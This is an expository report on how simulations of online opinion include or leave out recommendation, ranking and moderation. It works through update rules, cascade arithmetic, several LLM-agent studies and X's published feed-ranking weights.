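# Recommendation, ranking and moderation in simulations of online opinion: when leaving them out matters and how to put them in

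## How opinion models work and where the platform enters

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they influence one another. Its main tool is the opinion model, a set of rules for calculating everyone's next opinions from their present ones. Researchers can run the model on a computer to see whether a group ends up agreeing, splitting into camps or holding scattered views. The psychologist J. R. P. French published an early model in 1956 to explain findings about groups, and sociologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists have since built many more.

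Many of the newer models are about social media, where a platform such as X, Facebook, TikTok or Weibo selects the posts each user sees and their order. A simulation can represent this selection, but most have left it out and let users influence each other directly. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes work joining recommender systems to opinion models as limited but growing fast.

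*Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025), a survey of the field, defines an opinion model by a network of who can influence whom, a starting opinion for every person, and an update rule, which determines how a person's opinion changes after contact with other opinions. The modeller also has to choose whether everyone updates at once or people take turns, and this choice can change the outcome.

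### Three update rules

Write xᵢ(t) for the opinion of person i at time t, as a number from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour). In DeGroot averaging, which takes its name from the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person moves to a weighted average of the opinions in the group:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

The weight aᵢⱼ is how much person i heeds person j. No weight is negative, each person's weights add up to 1, and aᵢᵢ is the weight person i puts on their own present opinion. Hegselmann and Krause (2002) state in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* that if any two members of a group both put some weight on the same person, the whole group approaches a consensus, whatever opinions it started with. This condition is easy to meet, so plain averaging is a poor account of any society with lasting disagreements. Hegselmann and Krause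 quote Robert Abelson, who wondered in 1964 what one had to assume to get the divided communities that field studies kept finding.

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, offered one answer, which is that people stay partly attached to whatever they thought at first. In Hegselmann and Krause's notation the rule is:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)]

Here gᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures the attachment. At 0 the rule reduces to DeGroot averaging, and at 1 the person never moves. In one of Friedkin and Johnsen's examples, four people start with opinions of 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third ignores the others. Plain averaging would bring all four to 75. With the attachment, they settle into permanent disagreement at 60, 60, 75 and 75.

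Bounded confidence gets lasting disagreement by another route. People heed only those whose opinions are already close to their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over every j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

The threshold ε is the confidence level. The group tends to agree when ε is wide and splits into clusters that no longer influence each other when it is narrow. In a common variant, the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, two connected people meet at random, and each shifts their opinion partway toward the other's if the two opinions are close enough.

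### Language models as users

In recent years researchers have also built LLM-agent simulations, in which language models play the users and write, read and react to posts. Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, filled a small imitation of X with 30 such agents arguing about universal basic income. They then let 122 people use it for ten minutes, each alone with the agents. Every agent had an opinion between −1 and 1, a personality and a biography, which the program included in the prompt for writing that agent's posts. Each agent's feed showed the posts it had not yet seen whose authors had the most followers. For the human participants, the experimenters could set the feed to 70% posts in favour of a basic income or 70% against.

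An agent of this kind may have no written formula for changing its opinion. It reads some posts and produces the next one, but its opinions still follow a rule, which Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) tried to recover in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. They had groups of agents discuss contested topics, scored each post for its stance, and fitted DeGroot averaging, Friedkin–Johnsen and several extensions to the results. The fit improved greatly when they added a constant pull toward an opinion that depends on the language model and the topic, regardless of what the agents had read or where they had started. This cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. When such agents converge, the cause may therefore be this pull rather than the network or a feed.

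### Where the list of exposures comes from

Each of these rules, whether a formula or a language model, takes as input a list of the posts each user has been shown since the last step. An exposure is one user being shown one post. The update rule determines how an exposure affects an opinion, and another part of the model must determine which exposures happen.

In the older models, that other part is a fixed network. Friedkin and Johnsen's general scheme allows the influence weights to change between periods, but their basic model holds everything constant except the opinions. LLM-agent simulations can work the same way. For each agent, Probine and colleagues drew earlier posts at random from its connections, up to a set number, so every connection got an equal share of attention.

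This seems reasonable for a committee and may not be far off for some online services. The survey *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes the WeChat feed as mostly friends' posts with the occasional advertisement. But on TikTok and YouTube, a recommender system assembles the feed from the user's past behaviour, so who follows whom is a poor guide to who sees what.

On a platform of the second kind, several processes together produce the list of exposures. The follow network, the record of who follows whom, supplies an initial stock of posts. Recommendation adds posts from accounts the user does not follow, and it changes the network itself by suggesting accounts to follow. Cross-platform diffusion, the movement of posts, links or users from one platform to another, brings in more material. Through moderation, the platform removes, demotes or labels posts and suspends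 accounts. Ranking orders the remaining posts, usually by predicted engagement, the estimated chance that this user will like, share or comment. People stop scrolling at some point, so if 300 posts are eligible and the user reads 20, ranking determines which 20 exposures take place.

Each process fits naturally into the DeGroot formula if the weight aᵢⱼ is the share of user i's exposures that come from user j. Ranking raises some weights and lowers others. Recommendation puts a positive weight where the follow network had a zero. Demotion shrinks a weight, and suspension sets every user's weight on the account to zero. Material from another platform has no author inside the group, so it needs a separate term, much like the outside conditions in Friedkin and Johnsen's original equations.

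Opinion models have long been able to represent all this. Hegselmann and Krause point out that the weights may vary with time and with the opinions themselves, and one of their examples shows that the outcome can depend on how fast a weight fades. Two people start out disagreeing, and the first never listens to the second. If the second gives the first a weight of 1/t at each step t, starting from step 2, the two end in agreement. If the weight is 1/t² instead, the second person moves only halfway toward the first person's opinion. Hegselmann and Krause had hardening attitudes in mind, but the arithmetic would be the same for a feed that showed one user less and less of another. If the weights also respond to what users liked or shared, the model contains a feedback loop, in which users' reactions change what the platform shows, which changes later reactions.

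Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, show the platform inside a bounded-confidence rule. They simulate 500 users who follow about 15 accounts each. At every step a user's timeline holds the latest posts from those accounts plus ten that the platform recommends. The user ignores any post further than ε from their own opinion and moves toward the average of the rest:

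xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + α × [average opinion of the heeded posts − xᵢ(t)]

α sets the strength of influence. Opinions start evenly spread between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.45, so on average only about six of the fifteen followed accounts start within ε of the user's opinion. If a recommender picks the posts closest to the user's opinion, all ten of its posts will be within that range. The platform then supplies 10 of the 25 posts the user sees, but roughly 10 of the 16 that influence the user. Recommendation is the only part of the platform in this model, since the timeline has no order and nobody moderates it.

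Other models introduce the platform at different points. In the baseline of *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), a post goes only to its author's neighbours in the network. One alternative adds links to the network before users start to interact, like Facebook's "People You May Know". Another leaves the network unchanged but also delivers posts to users who are not the author's neighbours. *Popularity-driven interactions in multilayer bounded-confidence opinion dynamics* (2026) adds a second, "explore" layer to the friendship network, in which any user can meet any other. In *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), the platform picks which users will see each post, and these need not be the author's followers.

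*Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that can influence users only by choosing who observes whom. The platform changes neither the content of posts nor the accuracy of the information in them.

It is harder to tell whether a recommended post affects its reader as a friend's post does. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, argue that existing models typically fail to capture how people process personal recommendations. In their model, each person has a sensitivity to recommendations, and the response depends on what the person already believes, in keeping with confirmation bias.

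### Amplification, with three users

Amplification is the exposure that a post, an account or a type of content gets, relative to what it would get under a stated baseline feed. By convention, the baseline is usually a feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first, but Zhao and colleagues compare their recommenders with one that picks posts at random. The choice of baseline affects what modellers can measure. Under the usual baseline, a user never sees a stranger's post, so the amplification ratio for that post and user is undefined because its denominator is zero. The ratio can be calculated only over a larger audience that includes some of the author's followers.

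Suppose that three users follow each other, post equally often and hold opinions 0, 0.5 and 1. They update by DeGroot averaging, and each counts their own opinion as one of the three. Under the baseline feed every weight is one third, and everybody moves to (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. Now let the platform rank by predicted engagement, and let the third user's posts do well, so that this user gets half of everyone's attention and the others get a quarter each. Everybody moves to:

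¼ × 0 + ¼ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.625

There they stay. The third user's amplification is ½ ÷ ⅓ = 1.5, and that of the other two is 0.75. The consensus has shifted by an eighth of the scale although no user became more persuasive or more stubborn. (The example flatters the platform a little, since no feed controls how much weight people put on their own view.)

The same ranking moves opinions further under some update rules than under others. The table gives the three users' final opinions under each rule. For bounded confidence, the feed's weights apply only among the posts that a user takes into account.

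| Update rule | Equal attention | Third user gets half of the attention |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot averaging | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.625, 0.625, 0.625 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, half the weight on the first opinion | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.3125, 0.5625, 0.8125 |
| Bounded confidence, ε = 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 |
| Bounded confidence, ε = 0.4 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

Under Friedkin–Johnsen, the ranking moves everyone by half as much, and the gap between the highest and lowest opinions stays at 0.5, so the group shifts without becoming more or less divided. With ε at 0.5, the ranking has a larger effect than under plain averaging, because the third user initially ignores the first and so moves less. With ε at 0.4, no user influences any other, so the ranking has no effect. A modeller can therefore represent the platform exactly and still be badly wrong about opinion if the chosen opinion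 rule doesn't fit real people.

### How far a post travels

Exposure also governs how widely a post spreads, and here small changes in the feed can have large effects. The reproduction number, R, is a quantity from epidemiology. For posts it means the average number of further shares that one share causes:

R = viewers per share × chance that a viewer reshares

If each share reaches 50 people and 1% of them reshare, R is 0.5. One original share then leads on average to 0.5 more, these to 0.25 more, and so on. As long as R is below 1 the total is finite, and the mean size of the cascade, counting the original, is:

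1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

When R is 0.5, the mean cascade is 2 shares. If ranking raises the viewers per share from 50 to 80, R rises to 0.8 and the mean cascade to 5 shares, so 60% more viewers per share produces two and a half times as many shares. If demotion then halves the viewers per share to 40, the mean falls to about 1.7. When R is 1 or more, the formula no longer holds, and a cascade can grow until it runs short of people who have not seen the post. These calculations assume that R stays the same from one round of sharing to the next. In practice, audiences overlap, and later viewers may well care less than the first ones did.

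Models of spread commonly take the number of viewers from the network. In the independent cascade model, which Shirzadi and colleagues describe, each person who has just taken up an item gets one chance to pass it to each neighbour, with a fixed probability for each link. The number of viewers per share is therefore the number of neighbours. If a modeller fits the probabilities to real share counts, the fitted values will include the platform's effect on how many people see a post, because the counts depend only on the product of viewers per share and the chance that a viewer shares. A post that the feed showed to twice as many people will look like one that each viewer was twice as likely to share.

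### IntervenSim

Zhang, Ying and colleagues (April 2026) say that their simulation, *IntervenSim*, leaves the platform out. It simulates how the public reacts to a news event over several days, using language models to play two kinds of agent. Source agents stand for governments, media, institutions and opinion leaders. At each step a source agent either does nothing or picks one of five interventions: prohibition, refutation, publicity, response or announcement. Crowd agents stand for whole groups of people, such as students of a certain subject in a certain country, and about ten of them are enough for an event.

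In each round, the crowd agents take in the interventions and the general mood, discuss the event with one another and revise their attitudes. If there is no discussion or intervention to react to, they use bounded-confidence averaging instead. The source agents then see the new state of opinion and choose again.

Zhang and colleagues tested the simulation on real events from X, Reddit and Weibo, each with seven days of traffic. The average percentage error on views, likes, comments and shares taken together was 9.63%, which is 41.6% lower than the 16.48% for GA-S³, the best earlier simulation in the comparison. On a separate measure of how closely the simulated curve of views follows the real one over time, the error fell by 66.9%. They also ran ablations, which switch off one part of the model at a time and so can't measure the effect of parts the model never had. Without the source agents'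 interventions, the percentage error rose to 14.72%, so the interventions contribute a good deal to the model's accuracy.

The simulation includes little that represents the platform. A language model estimates the number of views from the crowd's opinions, its openness to discussion and the interventions so far, using a prompt which says that stronger support and wider discussion usually mean more engagement. Views therefore depend on opinion, whereas on a real platform people have to see a post before it can change their minds. Two of the interventions resemble platform actions, since prohibition restricts an event's spread, as moderation might, and publicity raises its visibility. But the crowd agents receive both as news to reason about, and there is no feed in which posts are ranked or removed.

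One of the test events shows where this could mislead. After a report that a school cafeteria had served spoiled pork, public attention peaked twice, and IntervenSim reproduces both peaks. When Zhang and colleagues delete the later official announcement from the simulation, the second peak disappears. The announcement may well have caused that peak, but a trending list or a ranking system that picked up the renewed discussion could also have produced much of it. Anyone using a model without either would have to attribute the whole peak to the announcement.

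Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their remarks on ethics that their framework does not model recommendation, ranking, moderation or cross-platform diffusion, and may therefore omit important sources of amplification, suppression or feedback. They do not estimate how much is missing. The close fit to real traffic does not provide an estimate either, because a model can match a curve of views even when its mechanisms are wrong.

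## Deciding whether a question needs the platform in the model

Whether a gap like the one in IntervenSim matters depends on what people want from the model. Suppose users in a simulation sort themselves into opposing camps. A sociologist might use it to show that some mechanism, such as a habit of following people one agrees with, is sufficient to produce camps. Leaving the platform out does not harm that claim if it is worded carefully. A campaign might use the simulation to forecast next month's opinion on a platform that keeps working as it does now, and the omission usually makes that forecast modestly worse. A regulator might use it to predict what would happen if the platform changed its feed, but a model without the platform will give either no answer or a wrong one.

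These uses are easy to mix up because the same code can serve all of them. *Inverse Generative Social Science*, a methodological essay on simulations built from individual actors, describes prediction as the most important of the goals that people confuse with explanation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) sort claims drawn from LLM-agent simulations into exploratory claims, claims about mechanisms, and claims about policies or interventions. They want the strictest checks on policy claims, because readers may take a simulated effect for a reliable prediction.

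### Showing that a mechanism is sufficient

One school of modellers holds that to explain a social pattern you have to grow it from the behaviour of individuals. *ABM fundamentalism* (2016), an essay on this school, quotes one of its leaders, Joshua Epstein, who qualifies the claim by saying that growing the pattern is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. A simulation can prove only that a mechanism could produce the pattern. Leaving out the platform is an advantage for this purpose, because if camps form in a model that has no feed algorithm, then camps can form without one.

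*Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) gives a very simple example. The model places 2,000 users at random in 20 communities and gives each user one of two opinions, which never changes. Users take turns meeting ten random members of their own community. If the share who agree with them is at or below a threshold θ, they move to another community chosen at random. With θ at 0.1, a user stays even when only two of the ten agree, but the communities still end up almost entirely one-sided.

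The reason is the small samples. In an evenly mixed community, the chance that at most one of ten contacts agrees with you is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Each user gets about 50 turns in a run, so roughly four users in ten would leave at some point even if the mix stayed even. But each departure slightly weakens the leaver's side in the old community and slightly strengthens it in the new one, which prompts more departures.

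Törnberg then adds a crude personalised feed, which guarantees that some fraction of a user's contacts are like-minded, and segregation falls. This follows almost arithmetically from the model's rules. At θ = 0.1 a user leaves only on meeting fewer than two like-minded people, so a feed that always supplies two keeps everybody where they are. The result depends on the assumptions that people judge a community by what the feed shows them and that only departures sort them. It is still a useful warning. The model without a feed correctly shows that segregation can arise without an algorithm, but it would be wrong, even within this model, to infer that adding one would make no difference or would increase segregation.

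There is some evidence that people behave roughly as the model assumes. On r/MensRights, a large Reddit forum, Törnberg measured how far each user's language in a given month was from the forum's average. Of the users closest to the average, 13.5% stopped posting for at least six months, compared with 20.0% of those furthest from it. However, distance in language is not the same as disagreement, and people stop posting for many reasons.

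Proving that a mechanism can produce a pattern also doesn't establish how much of the real pattern it accounts for. Following like-minded people may be enough to produce echo chambers, and so may a recommender. Simulating echo chambers with only one of them doesn't measure how much the other contributes to real ones.

### A minimal network of language models

The best-known recent case for minimal models is *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), which simulates a small social network of 500 LLM agents. Each agent has a persona drawn from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, with traits such as age, income, party and religion that a language model expands into a biography. The network starts with almost no structure. At each step, one randomly chosen agent may write a post about a news headline, repost something from its timeline, or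 follow another user. Larooij and Törnberg ran the simulation five times, for 10,000 steps each.

Three familiar features of online politics appeared. The first was the echo chamber. About 92% of follows stayed within the agent's own political group, which corresponds to an average E–I index of −0.84 (ties between groups minus ties within them, divided by all ties). Attention was also very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when a single account has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. Finally, more partisan agents tended to have slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.09. Correlations of this size account for only about 1% of the variation, and in one of the five runs the correlation with followers was just 0.01.

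This is a strong argument for leaving platforms out. The agents weren't instructed to prefer their own party, and the feed doesn't sort posts by politics. The patterns come from ordinary choices about what to repost and whom to follow, which reinforce each other because a repost shows its author to new people who may then follow. Larooij and Törnberg repeated the base runs with two other language models and found the same qualitative patterns. This check matters because LLM agents' behavior can depend on both the formatting of the prompt and the language model. When Ye and colleagues had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, changing only the layout of the persona text, from prose to a bulleted list, changed the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points with one language model and by about 1 with another.

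Larooij and Törnberg also tried six reforms, in forms more extreme than a real company would accept, and most achieved little. Showing agents more posts from the other party barely changed anything, since they kept engaging with their own side. Hiding biographies, or hiding follower and repost counts, had little effect on the overall structure. Favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning brought the E–I index only to −0.74 and concentrated attention further. If changes this drastic can't break up the echo chambers, a modeller who wants to explain echo chambers can reasonably start by modelling people and add the algorithm later. Field experiments in which changing the feed did not change political attitudes also support this approach.

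Two reforms did make attention more equal. Favouring posts with few reposts cut the following of the most-followed account from 203 to 132, with no measurable effect on the echo chambers or on the advantage of partisans. A chronological feed had much larger effects:

| Measure (average of five runs) | Base model | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, followers | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Gini coefficient, reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
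| Followers of the most-followed account | 203 | 56 |
| Reposts of the most-reposted post | 243 | 57 |
| Followers per agent | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The average number of followers did not change, so the reform redistributed attention without reducing it. Homophily, the tendency to follow one's own side, did not fall. The link between extremity and influence became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest this may be because extreme posts stand out more among neutral ones.

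The size of the drop in inequality shows that the base model contains an algorithm. Every timeline has ten posts, five from accounts the agent follows and five popular ones from accounts it doesn't. This report counts the second five as recommendation, with posts selected by engagement. The chronological version still shows five posts from strangers, but picks the newest ones instead of popular ones. So none of the runs used the usual baseline feed, which has only posts from followed accounts.

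Larooij and Törnberg nevertheless conclude that the dysfunctions can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". Their own figures are evidence against this for unequal attention. When popularity no longer determined which strangers' posts the agents saw, much of the inequality went away and the top account lost nearly three quarters of its followers. Their conclusion holds up better for echo chambers, which survived the change, but nobody has shown that they would also survive in this model without any posts from strangers. A run in which agents saw ten posts from followed accounts, and could discover new people only through reposts, would test this. The echo chambers would probably remain, given how firmly the agents stick to their own party.

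Leaving the platform out of an LLM-agent simulation is hard, because the modeller has to decide how many posts an agent reads and may choose a platform setting without meaning to. In a second simulation, Ye and colleagues gave 100 agents fixed views on AI regulation and let them see only their neighbours' posts. Raising the feed from 5 posts to 10 increased the share of interactions between agents on the same side from 54.2% to 56.8%. When the least segregated of three starting networks replaced the middle one, that share fell to 46.2%, so most interactions then crossed sides. This suggests that the starting network matters more than the length of the feed, although the two changes are not of comparable size.

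### Forecasting while the platform stays the same

A forecast only has to be accurate, and a model without the platform can often be accurate because two of its errors cancel out.

Suppose that everyone who sees a post reshares it with probability 0.03. The follow network alone would give each share 20 viewers, but ranking raises this to 30. The reproduction number, R, is then 30 × 0.03 = 0.9, and the mean cascade is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 shares. A modeller who knows the network but leaves out ranking has only 20 viewers per share, and so needs a reshare probability of 0.9/20 = 0.045 to reach the same R. The model then matches the mean cascade size exactly but overstates users' probability of resharing by 50%.

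| | True process, with ranking | Fitted model, without ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers per share | 30 | 20 |
| Reshare chance | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean cascade now | 10 | 10 |
| Mean cascade if people become half as likely to reshare | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Mean cascade if the platform switches ranking off | 2.5 | 10 |

If people lose interest and reshare half as often, R falls to 0.45 and the mean cascade is 1.8 in both columns, so the campaign can use either model. This also helps explain how IntervenSim can track a week of traffic without a feed.

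If the platform switches ranking off, the true R is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 and the mean cascade shrinks to 2.5. The fitted model has no ranking to switch off, so it still predicts a mean of 10, four times too high. More data of the same kind would not help, because the fitted model already matches the cascades. The modeller could get the right answer by cutting the fitted model's viewers by a third, but would first need records of who saw what, or an experiment with the feed, to learn that a third of the viewers come from ranking.

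Leaving the platform out can make even a pure forecast wrong. The figure of 1.8 assumes that ranking still supplies 30 viewers per share after people have lost interest, but a feed that ranks by engagement would probably show a less popular post to fewer people. If viewers per share fell to 25, R would be 0.015 × 25 = 0.375 and the mean cascade would be 1.6, even though the platform's code had not changed. A forecast can therefore omit the platform only if the relation between sharing and exposure stays the same, which unchanged software does not guarantee. Platforms also change their feeds continuously and rarely announce the changes, so a reshare chance fitted last year goes out of date without warning.

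Putting a recommender in the model does not solve the fitting problem by itself. Oliveira, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2025), in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, have one in theirs. A user's post reaches a follower with a probability that depends on how far apart their opinions are:

P = cos²((π/2)|bᵢ − bⱼ| + φ)

Oliveira and colleagues simulated opinions b between −1 and 1, with a recommendation algorithm φ. They fitted φ to Twitter data about Brexit in 2016 and about vaccines in Italy in 2018, along with how often users write something new, how far each post moves an opinion, and how long the simulation runs. They fitted all four only to the distribution of cascade sizes, which the simulation closely matched except for the very largest cascades. The greatest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions averaged 0.4 percentage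 points for Brexit and 1.4 for vaccines.

The fitted values of φ, however, are 1.366 for Brexit and 2.863 for vaccines, which give nearly opposite algorithms when put into the formula. In the Brexit fit, a post passes between two people of identical opinion 4% of the time, and between two people whose opinions differ by 1, half the length of the scale, 96% of the time. In the vaccine fit, the figures are 92% and 8%. Such a reversal is hard to believe, even though Twitter may have changed in two years and the debates were different. More likely, cascade sizes aren't enough to determine φ, and its fitted values reflect differences in the other three quantities or in things the model leaves out.

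The vaccine simulation ended with about as much polarisation as earlier work had measured in the real data, although the fit had not used that measurement. This is evidence that the model may correctly describe how cascades and polarisation are related. Using it to predict the effect of a new recommender on Twitter, by raising or lowering φ, would be much harder to justify.

### Predicting the effect of a change to the platform

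Some questions are about the effect of the recommender itself, so the model has to include one. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) considers Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that typically have 1,000 to 10,000 users each. Some of these servers are considering algorithmic feeds, but their past data can't show what a recommender would do there, since they have never had one. The paper therefore runs its simulation twice from identical conditions, once with recommendations and once without, and compares the results.

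That doesn't mean the effect will be large. In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) simulated four kinds of platform with two feed algorithms each to see when the algorithm matters. On the Reddit-like platform, users post into groups, and only members see the posts. On the Twitter-like one, posts go to followers. The Facebook-like one combines friends, groups and pages, and on the TikTok-like one every post is available to everybody. Each feed holds ten posts, either the newest or, under the algorithm called Hot, the most reshared.

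Each simulation had 10,000 users (9,000 users and 1,000 pages in the Facebook-like case) and ran for 10,000 steps. At each step, one random user could write a post or reshare one from the feed. Users reshared only posts whose quality was above their personal standard. Quality here means how informative a post is, from −1 (misleading) to 1 (factual). Saeed and colleagues ran each of the eight combinations ten times. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the chronological feed and the second is for the popularity feed.

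| Platform type | Posts that anyone saw | Viewers per post seen | Average quality of what users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.8% → 0.8% | 1.4 → 1.4 | 0.364 → 0.364 |
| Facebook-like | 8.8% → 5.0% | 38 → 115 | 0.409 → 0.481 |
| Twitter-like | 7.5% → 3.5% | 43 → 180 | 0.423 → 0.482 |
| TikTok-like | 16.9% → 0.2% | 13 → 5,807 | 0.382 → 0.032 |

The algorithm made no difference on the Reddit-like platform, but on the Facebook-like and Twitter-like platforms it concentrated attention on fewer posts and slightly improved their quality. Saeed and colleagues think this is because a post on those two platforms becomes popular only by passing through a chain of people who each check it against their own standard.

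On the TikTok-like platform, the popularity feed kept the earliest posts on top regardless of their quality. These posts entered everyone's feed and collected reshares, so newer posts, which had none yet, could not displace them. Average quality therefore depended on luck, ranging from −0.243 to 0.439 across the ten runs. The mean of 0.032 reflects that luck and does not show that the feed favored bad content. With the chronological feed, average quality varied by only 0.083 across runs.

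Saeed and colleagues' results fit better with the view that the effects of a platform's architecture and algorithm depend on each other than with their conclusion that architecture matters more. With chronological feeds, all four architectures gave nearly the same quality, between 0.364 and 0.423, so architecture on its own changed little. Quality collapsed only when an open architecture was combined with a popularity feed. A regulator who had studied the popularity feed only on the Twitter-like platform would have expected it to improve quality slightly on the TikTok-like one.

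There is also some reason to doubt the null result for Reddit. The 100 groups have 2,000 memberships in total, or 20 each, and the average user writes less than half a post in the whole run. By the end, a typical member has about nine posts to see in a feed that holds ten, so the algorithm has almost nothing to leave out and can hardly matter. Busy forums on the real Reddit receive far more posts than anyone reads, so the order could matter a good deal there. The simulation also has no moderators, human or automatic, and its users' standards never change.

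Before building anything, a modeller can compare the number of posts a user could see with the number the user reads. If people read nearly every eligible post, as in a small group chat, ranking can do little to change what they see, and leaving it out is safe even for questions about changing it. If far more posts are eligible than anyone reads, ranking could matter a great deal, depending on whether it picks different posts from those a chronological feed would show.

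## Modelling feed ranking and estimating its effect on exposure

On X, far more posts are eligible for a user's feed than the user reads, so a modeller needs to know how the platform chooses among them. X is the easiest large platform to study because it has published most of its recommendation code, while most of its rivals keep theirs secret. The company first released the code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. It published a new version in January 2026 and added the working weights that August.

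### How X orders a feed

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the 2023 system. When a user opened the "For You" feed, the system collected about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple statistical model, the Light Ranker, discarded the weaker candidates. A neural network, the Heavy Ranker, then took in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement. For each remaining post it estimated the chance that this user would reply, repost, like, click on the author's profile and so on. Finally, the system multiplied each chance by a fixed weight and added up the results:

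score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

The posts with the highest scores went to the top. The network predicts the chance of each reaction, but the company decides how much weight to give each one and can change the weights without retraining the network.

Some of the terms left out here are negative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes the heavy weight on signs of displeasure, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet", and that the published weights file changed once soon after its release. That change may be why *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives a reply the weight of 27 reposts rather than 13.5.

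The 2026 system still adds up weighted chances, but with different weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the August release, gives 20 for copying the post's link, 5 for a reply or a quote, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report to the moderators. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will react in that way, not the number of reactions the post has received. Many people misread the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and X had to add a note to the code the next day. The predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.012.

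*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the August code, describes in order several adjustments made after the sum. One holds back authors who post a lot. An author's best post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the next 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of posts by the same author already ranked higher. Another adjustment can lift a little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place. The system then keeps 50 posts and shows 35, because some will fail a later check on whether the user may see them.

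### Two posts and a change of weights

Suppose a user could see two posts. People tend to like and share post A, and to reply to post B. With the 2023 weights, A scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.285.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a repost | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a reply | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Score with reply weight 13.5 | 0.285 | 0.575 |
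| Score with reply weight 5 | 0.20 | 0.235 |
| Score with reply weight 5 and like weight 0.708 | 0.242 | 0.245 |

B's score was twice A's under the 2023 weights. With the reply weight cut to 5 and the others held fixed, B's score is less than a fifth higher than A's. A would score higher than B if the reply weight fell below about 3.8.

The last row uses the newest like weight, from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from around the start of December 2026 by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code with the help of AI. X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and changed the weight of "not interested" four times since August, most recently to −55.72. The thread gives no weight for an ordinary reply or repost, so the row assumes that these are still 5 and 1. With those weights, the two posts are practically tied. A simulation of X should therefore state the date of its weights.

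Although the base reply weight has fallen since 2023, the weight has risen for original posts whose author and the user follow each other. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the reply weight for these posts, which makes it 20. If A came from a mutual follow and B did not, A would score 0.35 under the August weights, well above B's 0.235. B would also rank below A if it were its author's second post in the feed (0.235 × 0.625 = 0.147), or if the user did not follow its author, since X multiplies the scores of such posts by 0.75. A model that copies the published weights but omits these adjustments can easily rank posts in the wrong order.

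### From score to exposure

A score affects exposure through the position it gives the post. A simple way to model the effect of position is to assume that a user who has just read one post goes on to the next with a fixed probability q. The chance of seeing the post in position r is then:

P(seen) = qʳ⁻¹

If q is 0.9, an invented but not absurd figure, the user always sees the first post, has a 39% chance of seeing the tenth and a 3% chance of seeing the thirty-fifth. The average visit covers about ten posts. A modeller who knows the average number of posts read per visit, N, can use q = 1 − 1/N as a first approximation.

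Suppose that 1,000 users could see both A and B. Under the 2023 weights, B is third in everyone's feed and A is sixteenth, because many other posts score between 0.285 and 0.575. Under the August weights, B is still third, but only two posts come between them, so A is sixth. B gets 0.9² × 1,000 = 810 exposures in both cases. A's exposures nearly triple, from 206 to 590, even though its score has fallen, because its competitors' scores have fallen further. The reproduction number, R, is proportional to viewers per share, so A's R would also nearly triple if shared posts moved up the feed in the same way.

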